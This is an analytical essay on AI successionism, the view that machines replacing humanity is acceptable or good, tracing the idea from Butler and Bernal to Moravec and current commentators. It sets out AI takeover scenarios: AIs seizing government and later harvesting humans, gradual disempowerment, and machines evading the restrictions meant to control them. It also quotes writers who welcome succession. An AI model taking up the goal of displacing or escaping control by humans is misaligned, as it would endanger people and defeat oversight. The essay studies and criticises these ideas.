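# Machines as Humanity's Successors: From Moravec's Mind Children to AI Successionism

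## What does it mean to call machines humanity's successors?

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, good or even required for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity, either by taking control of the future or by existing in its place. In this debate, a successor is a being or civilisation that takes over humanity's role in shaping the future. The idea is much older than the name. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed such a future in a 1988 book, and people in and around the AI industry have revived the idea since about 2015. Its opponents include AI safety researchers, as well as writers who distrust those researchers nearly as much as they distrust the successionists.

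Arguments about machines as humanity's successors tend to go wrong early, because someone who says "AI is the next step in evolution" may be predicting the succession, accepting it as inevitable, welcoming it or urging others to bring it about. The sentence also leaves open what kind of being would take over and what would happen to the people alive at the time.

### Four claims

The claim that succession will happen is a forecast, and evidence about technology, economics and politics bears on it. A second claim is that succession would be acceptable, meaning that humans would do no wrong in letting it happen. A bolder claim is that succession would be good, so that a future controlled by machines would be better than one in which humans remained in control. The boldest claim is that we ought to bring succession about, by building the successors or at least by not obstructing them.

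A person can accept the forecast that machines will replace humanity without accepting the other claims. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch put the chance that humanity survives the development of AI at about 15%. He thinks replacement is likely and is appalled by it, and he went into the healthcare business partly in the hope of raising that number. A person could also consistently think a machine civilisation would be splendid and doubt that anyone will ever manage to build one.

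It is also possible to accept one of the moral claims and reject another. If a machine world would be exactly as good as a human one, succession might be acceptable without being an improvement. Even if the outcome would be good, every available way of reaching it might involve killing people or risking their lives without their consent, and many moral views would then forbid pursuing it. Someone who believes succession is unavoidable, and regrets it, may still think we ought to work on getting the best successor we can, a position that can be mistaken for enthusiasm.

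Nina Panickssery writes in *Why I am not a successionist* that she would understand successionists if they were only consoling themselves that some AI beings will carry on after an inevitable human end. She objects to their further advice that we should be happy about that end and choose it. People move easily from the consolation to the advice, and Jan Kulveit offers a possible reason in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Setting aside whether such ideas are true, he suggests that one common reason ideas spread is that they explain away a tension. Someone who expects machines to replace humanity and helps to build them anyway faces a fairly obvious tension, and deciding that the replacement is good would resolve it.

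### Three kinds of successor

Humans might become the successors themselves, by altering their biology or by uploading, which is copying or transferring a person's mind to a computer. Many transhumanists, who want humans to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, hope for this. They call the result a posthuman, a being descended from or made by humans that differs too much from us to count as human. Humans might also merge with AI systems, so that the successor is part person and part machine. Or engineers might build AIs that were never human, and these might take over.

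The routes to machine succession are not sharply separated. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has long talked of a "merge", and The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* collects his descriptions, which range from people becoming close friends with a chatbot to what he called the "full-on-crazy version", in which we upload our brains to the cloud. Still, the route matters morally. An uploaded person can at least argue, as an AI that was never human cannot, that she is still herself and so has lost nothing by the change. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be right.

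Successors of human origin might still not leave ordinary humans in charge. One commenter on Critch's post on the forum LessWrong expected a short period of cyborgs, followed within a few years by purely digital humans. The vast majority of people would remain unenhanced and become, relatively speaking, "wards of the state", at the mercy of the digital humans and the AIs. The commenter considered this path risky but the only plausible one.

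### What would become of humans

"Replace" can mean several things. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) distinguishes human extinction from permanent disempowerment. It also distinguishes a sudden hostile takeover from a process in which people gradually cede control as AI systems take over economic, political and social functions. Either process could lead to either outcome.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. On this definition, extinction is a complete loss of control, since no one is left to set goals, but a well-fed and contented population could also have lost control if it no longer decided anything that mattered. Humans could also lose control without any AI gaining it, simply because AI had disrupted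 the systems they rely on, so succession also requires something else to direct events in their place. Bales (2024), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, uses the term disenfranchisement for cases where AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. He distinguishes this from domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people, and from incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want.

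Humans could be killed off, or they could die out by choice. In the gentlest version, people have fewer children in each generation until nobody is left, perhaps because some prefer an artificial companion or heir. No one dies early or is forced to take part. But this would require extraordinary unanimity, because humanity would survive if any group kept having children.

The route to extinction that worries Critch most, which he calls industrial dehumanization, falls somewhere between these. He gives it a 50% chance, on top of a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work) and dies as a result. In this scenario, companies automate mining, construction, manufacturing and freight until machines can sustain an economy without people. Industries that serve only humans, such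 as farming and healthcare, decline, and pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict kills the remaining population. Only a small fraction of humans consents to this throughout. The percentages are Critch's own forecast and he offers no model behind them, but the mechanism shows how a succession could kill people without anyone having planned a massacre.

These fates can also occur in sequence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems announce themselves as the new government, and their human allies win a war against the humans who refuse. The survivors lead pleasant lives under AI rule, and many fall in love with AI companions. Later, when the economy no longer needs human workers, the machines harvest the biosphere, including people, for materials and fuel. Anyone who accepts the pleasant life under AI rule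 therefore needs some reason to think it would last.

### Control and experience

Rudolf Laine, a critic of successionism, distinguished two forms of it in a 2026 essay on his blog No Set Gauge. Control successionism is the view that AIs rather than humans should steer the future, whether or not humans survive. Experiential successionism is the view that a world with AI minds and no humans could be at least as good as a human world.

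Laine finds a mild form of control successionism entirely reasonable. AI might make new institutions possible, for example because an AI official, unlike a human bureaucracy, could be provably incorruptible. He is troubled by the idea that humans should not choose and judge at all, even about their own lives. He traces both kinds of successionism to a belief that moral value is abstract, with no special tie to human beings. That seems right for experiential successionism but doubtful for control successionism, since a person could hand control to AIs for humans' sake, expecting AIs to look after people better than people do.

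So a future can fit one view without fitting the other. One in which machines govern and humans live happily under them fits the first view but not the second. The reverse could happen if humans kept control to the last and decided, with full authority, to leave the world to AI minds. Uploads are hard to classify because Laine contrasts organic life with AIs, and a person running on a computer is not obviously either.

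Experiential successionism rests partly on the concept of a moral patient, which recurs throughout the debate. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. A dog is one on most views, and a car is not, although wrecking it may wrong its owner. If AIs could never be moral patients, nothing could go well or badly for anyone in a world containing only AIs.

Many successionists add that a mind's substrate, the material it runs on, does not matter morally. On this view, if a silicon mind had the same experiences as a human one, those experiences would count equally. The claim is conditional, so it does not establish that silicon can support experience, let alone that any existing system has it.

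Impersonal value is goodness judged by what a world contains, regardless of who gains or loses. By this standard, replacing one population with another whose lives are equally good makes the world worse only by whatever suffering the replacement involves. Whether better lives would justify the replacement is a separate question.

On a person-affecting view, by contrast, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The joy AIs would experience is then no reason to create them, and killing people to make room for them harms the people killed. But the same view gives little reason to object if humanity dwindles voluntarily and the last generations live well, because it is hard to identify anyone for whom that outcome is worse.

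### The word and an objection to it

Laine credits Critch with naming successionism, seemingly correctly. Critch's 2024 post introduces the word "for lack of a better term", which suggests that he chose the label himself. The word was in use by 12 October 2024, the date of a reply that links to his post. Someone may have used it earlier, for instance in conversation or on X, and Critch does not claim to have been first.

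He used the word more narrowly than people do now, for someone who expects machines to lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts it. But he included a wider range of motives, many of which have little to do with philosophy. Alongside people who see AIs as humanity's children or who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, he lists misanthropes, people in love with an AI, and people too selfish or short-sighted to care what happens after they get what they want. Later usage focuses more on moral principle. Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, defines successionists as people who think AI is our "rightful heir" and possibly our moral superior, so that it would be wrong to keep it down.

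Émile Torres (2026) responds to that definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres, a philosopher who has traced the history of these ideas with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objects that the word draws attention to one faction and away from a larger one. AI successionists want to build autonomous machines that displace us. Torres argues that many transhumanists reject this but still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Readers who learn only about AI successionism will wrongly conclude that everyone else in Silicon Valley wants humanity to continue.

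The original usage did cover people who would give up humanity for a posthuman future, since Critch's list includes "sacrificial transhumanism". This is only a partial answer, because Critch's general definition still describes machines as the successor species, and the Vox definition covers only AI.

The larger difficulty is that Torres infers that people who want posthumans also want humans gone. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans stay, from a "replacement view", but holds that coexistence is totally implausible because posthumans would have no use for us and we would be consuming resources they could put to other purposes. Even if that forecast is correct, people who disbelieve it are not in favour of extinction. Torres cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical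 limitations" and that they carry risks. Amodei does not say there that biological humans should make way, and Torres concedes that he would probably never say so publicly.

Some people would accept the end of biological humanity as long as uploaded humans took its place, and a survey or article that covered only people who favor AI successors would miss them. It seems best to keep the term "AI successionism" for the view about AIs, and to ask transhumanists separately whether they expect unenhanced humans to survive and whether they would mind if unenhanced humans died out.

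### Four statements, sorted

An unnamed employee of a large AI lab told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that permanent rule by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option for humanity once such a system existed. Altman wrote in 2017, as quoted in The Nation, that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away or find "a successful merge". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk used the same image in a post on 5 October 2026, reproduced in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". In a 1989 article quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec described himself as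 a writer who "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has entered its final century and then offers ideas for helping this along.

| Speaker | Will it happen? | Moral claim | Successor | Fate of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | Yes, once superintelligence exists | Not good, but better than everyone dying | AI | Survive without control |
| Altman, 2017 | Yes, in one form or the other | None outright; holds out merger as the alternative to fading | AI, or merged humans | Fade away, or merge |
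| Musk, 2026 | Not stated | Good | AI | Not stated |
| Moravec, 1989 | Yes, within a century | Good, and worth helping along | AI | The human race ends |

Judging by these words, the lab employee is not a successionist. He prefers AI rule to extinction, as nearly anyone would, but that is different from finding AI rule acceptable. Altman's sentence is closer to transhumanism than to AI successionism, and Torres also thinks Altman does not appear to be an AI successionist.

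Musk's post is the hardest to interpret. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The metaphor does suggest this, since a bootloader's work is over once the main system is running. But Musk praises an achievement without saying what happens to the people who achieved it. Someone who expected humans to travel to the stars alongside the machines could have written the same sentence.

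Moravec's position is clearer. The word "cheerfully" shows that he welcomes the succession he forecasts, and by offering to help, he at least comes close to claiming that we ought to bring it about. This one sentence does not show whether he thought other people had a duty to help, or how he expected the last humans to live.

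## Who imagined machine successors before Moravec?

The forecast that machines will take over from humanity is at least 125 years older than *Mind Children*, the 1988 book in which Moravec welcomed it. The first writers to describe such a future treated it as a joke or a calamity, and writers began to welcome it only much later. Of the three best-known authors who later warmed to it, two imagined a successor that had once been a person.

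### Butler's joke

Samuel Butler, a recent Cambridge graduate, was running a sheep farm in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler observed that machines had developed from the lever to the great steamship much as animals had developed from simpler ancestors, but far faster. Usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. He asked what creature would follow man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

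Butler wrote that these successors would be better than us as well as stronger, with no jealousy, greed or guilty conscience. Humans would live on as their domestic animals, probably more comfortably than in our "present wild state", because the machines would treat us as kindly as we generally treat horses and dogs. He also claimed that meat-eating has made livestock happier on balance, which suggests he may not have been entirely serious.

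Butler expected machines to stay kind to humans because they needed people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, and would suffer badly if humans died out. But he saw that this would hold only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which humans were eager to help them do. He ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. If readers objected that they could no longer manage without machines, he argued, that would only prove that they were already slaves.

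Butler probably meant neither the praise nor the war seriously. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a letter to Darwin in May of that year, he called the theory that machines will supplant us "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He wanted to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible, and his concealed target was Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity, *Analogy of Religion* (1736). He had a motive to disown the theory, though, because some critics had read the chapters on machines as mockery of Darwin, whom he admired. He also expressed regret about that reading in the preface to the second edition, which the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes.

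However, Butler wrote about evolving machines at least four times in nine years, which suggests he wasn't merely joking. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, treat the machine chapters as representative of his own thinking, although he gave the arguments to characters in a novel. The letter to Darwin seems to be better evidence of what he believed. His argument may still be better than he thought it was, and the version in *Erewhon* is stronger than the one in the newspaper.

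In the novel, machines evolve through the market. They benefit from people's preference for material over spiritual interests, and people put enormous effort into making them "breed" better. A machine doesn't have to copy itself, because machines can reproduce as a society in which some make others, much as a flower may need a bee to reproduce. They also spare people so much exertion that human bodies degenerate. Nobody plans the succession, and it doesn't require hostile machines. The Erewhonians find the argument convincing and destroy most of their advanced machinery.

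Butler had also tried out a rival picture. In an 1865 piece, *Lucubratio Ebria*, he treated machines as extra limbs, and he called humans "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". On that view machines extend us and there is no second species to do the replacing. (Moravec would later turn the family relation round and make the machines our children.)

### Two Victorian variations

George Eliot took up the theme in 1879, in a chapter called "Shadows of the Coming Race". Her narrator expects machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put labourers out of work, then intellectuals, and eventually humans die out. Unlike Butler's machines, which enjoy a perpetual calm, Eliot's carry on exchanges as intricate as human language with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Experiential successionists still have to rule out such a future.

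Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin consider it perfectly possible that she came up with the idea independently. She had read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication, and her partner was writing about whether animals are machines.

By about 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall had imagined machines that could evolve, though he did not say they would replace us. In a paper for a Cambridge discussion club, he described a machine full of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, a band between them tightened, so that later one would tend to turn the other. The machine would thus learn by association. If it also made slightly varying copies of itself, natural selection would act on the copies, and Marshall thought this might even give them sympathy and moral character. The paper was not published until 1994, so it can have had little influence,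 but it suggests how easily a reader of the new evolutionary writing could arrive at the idea of evolving machines.

### Bernal's mechanised humans

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist, imagined successors who had once been human. His scenario begins with a physiologist who breaks his neck and must choose between losing his body and losing his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive and connect its nerves to instruments. If the result is tolerable, healthy people start to choose it too, after 60 to 120 years of ordinary life spent on activities such as dancing, poetry and love-making.

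Bernal's transformed person is a brain in a short, rigid cylinder. An artificial heart and lungs supply the blood, and the nerves run to telescopes, microphones and mechanical limbs. Brains then connect to each other and form compound minds, which outlive their members because new brains join as old ones die. Finally, synthetic parts replace the brain cells. Containing no organic material would be an advantage in space, where most of this life would take place. Bernal wrote that the new life "conserves none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

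Bernal said that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one would not break the continuity of consciousness, but he gave no argument for this. If he was wrong, his gradual route would have the same result as replacing people with strangers. He also allowed that consciousness might eventually vanish, and it is hard to see what would then be left of the spirit.

Independent machines hardly feature in the book. Bernal expected people to make artificial life, but to use it as a servant and let it evolve freely only in experiments. In today's terms he was closer to transhumanism than to AI successionism, though an outsider would see the final stage he imagined as a civilisation of machines.

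Bernal did not expect everyone to come along. He pointed out that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it, and guessed that scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would split off from the rest. He saw two obstacles to this split. Science has to recruit its talent and technical help from the wider population, and scientists feel loyal to humanity and would be shocked to hear that they were founding a new species. He expected both obstacles to weaken as scientific institutions gained money and independence. The rest of the population, living in peace and plenty, might not notice the split until it was too late to do anything about it.

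Bernal described two fates for those left behind, depending largely on whether the new beings moved into space. If there was not room for both types, the "better organized beings" would reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a nuisance. If the new beings had moved into space, they could leave the Earth to the old humanity as "a human zoo", run so well that its inhabitants would not know they were under observation. Torres and transhumanists now dispute whether posthumans and ordinary humans would coexist, a question Bernal had already raised in 1929.

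It is harder to say whether he approved. He gave the scheme, "or something like it", an even chance of happening, but he had opened the book by warning that desires are the most misleading guides to prediction. Some of his language suggests approval. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and suggested that the people left behind might be those "too stupid or too stubborn to change". But he also admitted that the programme must look pointless from the present, and that the physical changes might wreck the minds of those who underwent them. He ended by asking, without answering, whether we should turn away from a future that offends our earliest desires or let our desires change to serve it.

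Bernal comes closest to a defence in the previous chapter, where he observes that an educated Athenian might not have thought modern civilisation a worthy culmination of his efforts either. We pursue what we want, change in getting it, and then want something new. This is a fair warning against judging the distant future by present taste. But as a reason to go ahead, it would justify any change that altered our desires so thoroughly that the people it produced approved of it. In a 1968 foreword, Bernal still thought the book had "validity", but he said its closing chapters needed the most alteration.

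### Clarke, Jastrow and the approach to a welcome

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke brought the idea to a much larger audience. His *Profiles of the Future* (1962) began as a series of essays for *Playboy*, according to the 1999 foreword, which Arsov (2025) reproduces in *Quotes*. In a chapter called "The Obsolescence of Man", Clarke claimed that it is more accurate to say "that tools invented Man" than the reverse. Using tools favoured an upright posture and skilful hands in our prehuman ancestors, and so helped produce the humans who made them obsolete. Clarke expected our own tools to make us obsolete too. He thought machines would become much more intelligent than their builders, and that even less intelligent machines might escape our control simply because of their speed.

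One weakness of the comparison is that a computer has no biological ancestors, whereas the creatures that displaced the ape-men were descended from ape-men. Moravec would answer that culture can produce an heir, just as genes can.

In a later essay, *The Mind of the Machine*, Clarke called the thinking machine the marvel "most fraught with promise and peril". Still, he ended the chapter on obsolescence by accepting that our species need not last for ever. He borrowed Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched between the animal and the superhuman, and thought that to have been such a rope would be a noble purpose. His welcome was rather mournful, but it went further than Bernal's because he was prepared to let machines that had never been human succeed us.

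People interested in extraterrestrial life made similar forecasts for a different reason. If other civilisations exist, many may be millions of years older than ours and would have had plenty of time to replace their biological bodies with machines. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, credits Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway with raising the possibility in 1966 that such intelligence would be artificial, and he takes the novelist Olaf Stapledon as his model for thinking on this timescale. But even if machine intelligence is common in the universe, it doesn't follow that machines should succeed humanity.

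At the end of *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), the astronomer Robert Jastrow imagined a scientist copying the contents of his mind into a computer and living on inside it, free of the weaknesses of the body. Jastrow considered this the mature form of intelligent life and was plainly pleased by the prospect. His successor is an uploaded human mind, though, and someone who thinks the computer holds only a copy would say that the scientist had died and been replaced by a close imitation.

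### Are the roots religious?

Sigal Samuel argued in Vox in May 2026 that successionism has religious roots, citing the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, the Russian Cosmists, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the biologist Julian Huxley. Some of their ideas do resemble successionist ones. Pico's God tells Adam that he has no fixed nature and may shape himself as he likes. Teilhard thought evolution was converging on a final union of minds, which he called the Omega Point. Bernal's compound minds look like a secular version of it.

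Resemblance alone does not show that one writer influenced another. Historians cannot settle whether Eliot got the idea for her machines from a novel published in the same city seven years earlier, so the claim that a fifteenth-century oration influenced today's AI companies needs strong evidence. Some of the proposed precursors also had different aims. Nikolai Fedorov, the founding figure of Russian Cosmism, wanted science to resurrect every human who had ever died, which is nearly the opposite of letting our descendants replace us.

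The best-documented link is between Teilhard and Huxley. Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main work, and his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" helped give that movement its name. But both men were writing about humanity's own further development. Bernal's book also came out decades before Teilhard's main work and Huxley's essay, so it could not have drawn on either. McCray (2015), in *Worldly Devils*, lists Julian and Aldous Huxley among Bernal's colleagues, but that does not show who influenced whom, or on what. The physicist Frank Tipler is a stronger case for Samuel. In the 1980s he took the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard for a theory in which life, by then running on machines, lasts until the end of the universe.

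As religion gives way to science, Bernal wrote, "the paradisical future of the soul fades before the Utopian future of the species". He also thought that even the least religious people hope for some superhuman event that will perfect or destroy the world without their help, and that this hope distorts our thinking about the future. These remarks suggest that machine successors may appeal to people for some of the reasons heaven does, but they do not show that the idea came from religion. Even if it did, that would not show that the idea is false, any more than Butler's joke does.

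Some of the documented borrowing is entirely secular. Taylor and Dorin note that Alan Turing explicitly referred to Butler in 1951 when he discussed machines overtaking us. In early 2001, a member of the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, wrote in *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke* about how frightening transhumanist writing can be to ordinary people. He said this reminded him of an essay on artificial intelligence that he had read in the late 1960s, probably in his cousin's copy of *Playboy*.

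## What did Moravec argue, and why did he welcome it?

Hans Moravec told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* was among the first science-fiction books he owned. When he was about ten, a book club offered three free books, and he picked the ones that looked thickest in the illustration. He identified with a giant computer in another of the three. He also remembered being disappointed as a child when he realised that he was not a robot.

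His case for machine successors came mainly from his work, though. *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile in *Wired*, describes how Moravec spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 he had one that succeeded three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet. Moravec concluded that machines lacked computing power, while most AI researchers of the time thought they lacked the right program. He reasoned that seeing and moving, which people do without effort, take far more computation than chess or logic, a contrast researchers now call Moravec's paradox. He joined Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, and Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* in 1988.

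### The genetic takeover

The argument that Moravec made in *Mind Children* is about evolution, and it has five steps:

1. Humans inherit in two ways. We get our bodies from genes, and we get a fast-growing stock of information from culture, which people store in their nervous systems, in libraries and in computers.
2. Culture evolves faster than genes do, and inventions since the printing press have sped it up further.
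3. Culture still depends on living human beings, but machines do more each year to maintain and extend it.
4. Machines will come to match every essential human function, physical and mental. They will then be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
5. From that point culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, without human bodies or the genes that build them.

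When this happens, Moravec wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called the change a genetic takeover because one carrier of inheritance replaces another. *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (Moravec, 1989) argues that the takeover has already begun and that the thinking robot will merely finish it.

The first three steps are ordinary history. They require only that culture keeps growing and that machines carry more of it, not that culture already outweighs our genes. The fourth is a forecast about engineering, and Moravec spent years trying to put a date on it. Butler had already seen in 1863 how much depended on this step.

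Even if machines can carry on a culture without us, the fifth step doesn't establish that they will, or that we will be gone. Yet Moravec predicted that cultural change would sweep humanity away and that our "own artificial progeny" would usurp our place. To reach that conclusion, he needs the further premise that machines will compete with humans for the same resources and win. He supplied it in his later writing, where most of the competition takes place in space.

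The five steps don't imply that the takeover would be good. Moravec had separate reasons for welcoming it.

### The power of a brain

To predict when the fourth step would come, Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to run to do the work of a human brain, and then how soon people could afford one. In *Rise of the Robots*, a December 1999 article in *Scientific American*, he began with the retina, the patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it well enough to compare it with a computer program.

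The retina's circuits detect edges and movement in about a million tiny regions of the image, and each region makes about ten detections a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a program needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection. So to keep up with a retina, a computer must execute

1,000,000 regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second,

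or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The circuitry that does this work weighs about 0.02 grams. A brain weighs about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), as in *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of his 1999 figure. He estimated the retina at a billion operations a second in both 1993 and 1999, so the whole difference comes from how he scaled that up to the brain. In 1993 he multiplied by 10,000, and in 1999 he multiplied by 75,000 and rounded up. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called the number "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

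The method assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, although the retina is a specialised organ and other tissue may work differently. It also measures nerve cells by the program that could replace them, and nobody has such a program for most of the brain.

Still, the date depends little on the estimate. Moravec calculated that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. A tenfold error in the estimate is a little over three doublings, so it would move the date by about three to seven years. The forecast depends much more on whether the doubling continues and whether a computer with the power of a brain would soon gain the abilities of one.

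Moravec was also less precise about the doubling than his graphs suggest. In 1999 he wrote that a personal computer was a million times too weak and would need 30 or 40 years to catch up "at the present pace". A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at the pace of the 1990s. His estimate fits the slower rates of earlier decades. A year later he changed it to "two or three decades".

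Moravec also kept pushing back his forecast of when machines would match humans. In the 1970s he thought it might happen by the mid-1980s. Around 1978 he recalculated and added some years. After collecting 100 data points on the history of computing, he settled on "within forty years" in his 1988 book, or about 2028. In his 1999 book he moved the date to 2040, about 12 years later.

### Four generations of robots

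Moravec expected robots to pass through roughly the same stages as animals did, and in 1993 he gave each stage a decade.

| Generation | New ability | Dates given in 1993 | Power, early 1990s estimate | Power, 1999 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Moves about and handles objects under fixed programs | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS (reptile) | 5,000 MIPS (lizard) |
| Second | Learns from signals of success and failure | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS (mammal) | 100,000 MIPS (mouse) |
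| Third | Simulates the world and rehearses in it | 2020–2030 | 1 million MIPS (primate) | 5 million MIPS (monkey) |
| Fourth | Reasons | 2030–2040 | 30 million MIPS (human) | 100 million MIPS (human) |

(The figure of 30 million comes from Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a shorter version of the 1993 essay. The original has 3 million, which is less than the power it assigns to a brain and looks like a misprint.)

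In a kitchen too cramped for its task, a first-generation robot fails until its owner clears a space or finds new software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then probably finds a way round the problem. A third-generation robot practises in simulation beforehand and is likely to succeed at the first attempt. A fourth-generation robot can also reason about what it simulates. If someone mentions that the bath is running, it works out that the water will overflow and goes to turn off the tap.

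Moravec's schedule has been only partly right. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived as an early household product, as he predicted, but the person-sized robot he expected by 2010, able to do almost any simple chore, did not. He expected reasoning to come last, in the 2030s, but programs that converse and reason came well before any robot that most people would trust with the housework. His own paradox, that reasoning is the easy part for a computer, might have led him to expect this order.

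In July 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans published a profile of Moravec in *New York* magazine. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), Moravec told him that the 1988 prediction was more or less on track. Kagan-Kans found the method crude and the estimate of the brain's computing power dubious, and he noted that computing power had grown unevenly since 1988. But he thought the prediction had proved accurate, and he called the emphasis on computing power brilliant. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the essayist Gwern (2026) writes of Moravec's "vindication".

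That verdict seems right about computing power, though a little early, since 2028 has not come yet. It seems too generous for the rest of what he expected. Moravec thought that engineers would design advanced AI by hand, as a set of modules with particular skills. Today's systems are mostly neural networks, which develop their own internal structure from data. Geoffrey Hinton worked on such networks in the 1980s a few metres from Moravec's office, but Moravec considered them a dead end. In the 2026 interview, Moravec joked about how suddenly Hinton's silly ideas had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation.

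### A pension from birth

Moravec's mistake about neural networks matters because his plan for keeping humans comfortable depended on modules that people could program.

Moravec's plan began with an economic problem. Once robots did all the work in farming and manufacturing, people could earn money only by amusing one another, and the robots would buy none of their services. Money would pile up in the industries, with no way back to customers. Shareholders would still do well, but Moravec doubted that a majority with votes and free time would put up with hereditary capitalists for long.

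Moravec proposed taxing the robot companies and paying out the proceeds as pensions, by extending the American social security system and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He thought "pension" was the right word because he was describing the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". He cited Kuwait and Switzerland as partial precedents, and he thought our hunter-gatherer past had prepared us well for life as the idle rich.

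In Moravec's plan, humans would stay in charge by keeping the vote to themselves. He had "few qualms" about holding even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Powerful reasoning modules would plan a company's actions, while much simpler modules would set its goals. Humans could write something like the whole of corporate law into the simpler modules. If a company went rogue anyway, other companies would have built-in instructions to suppress it, by force if necessary.

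Moravec himself foresaw that companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology, and that the superintelligences would come to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". This would be a problem because the same people, as voters, were supposed to control the machines. It is doubtful that such voters could still set their own goals and achieve them, which is how Chin and colleagues define control.

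Platt objected that robots built to compete would look for loopholes, and that adding a second set of rules to catch breaches of the first would not solve this. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people made the machines, and that writing their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

By 2026 he had given up on this. He told Kagan-Kans that restricting neural networks wouldn't work very well because they could already get round the restrictions people put on them. He expected the machines to go their own way and thought we would have to make room for them. This removes the safeguard from his own plan, yet he did not come to oppose AI, so his approval evidently never depended much on the pension.

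### The Exes

Moravec saw the retirement as temporary. He expected some people to want minds and bodies far beyond the human range, which would make them dangerous neighbours. As a compromise, he suggested that anyone could exceed the limits by giving up legal status as a human being. They would lose police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, and in return would receive a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space.

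He called these emigrants Exes. The name also covered machines that had lost their owners, such as an asteroid research station whose company had gone bankrupt. With no human voters to direct them, these machines would rewrite themselves, and their built-in laws would gradually lose importance. Human and corporate Exes would trade designs until nobody could tell which had once been human.

Moravec imagined a rich ecology of such beings, which would settle most of their conflicts through bargains and mergers. They would also compete, and any that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten". He added that this might be the routine fate of humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". He told Platt he did not think humanity would last long once the machines in space turned their attention to the planet, but that the takeover would be "swift and painless" because the machines would be so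 far beyond our understanding.

Moravec argued that humans could escape by uploading their minds. In the operation he described, the patient stays awake throughout as a robot surgeon works down through the brain in thin slices. The surgeon's sensors analyse the nerve cells in each slice, a computer simulates them, and the surgeon removes the slice. At the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on a machine.

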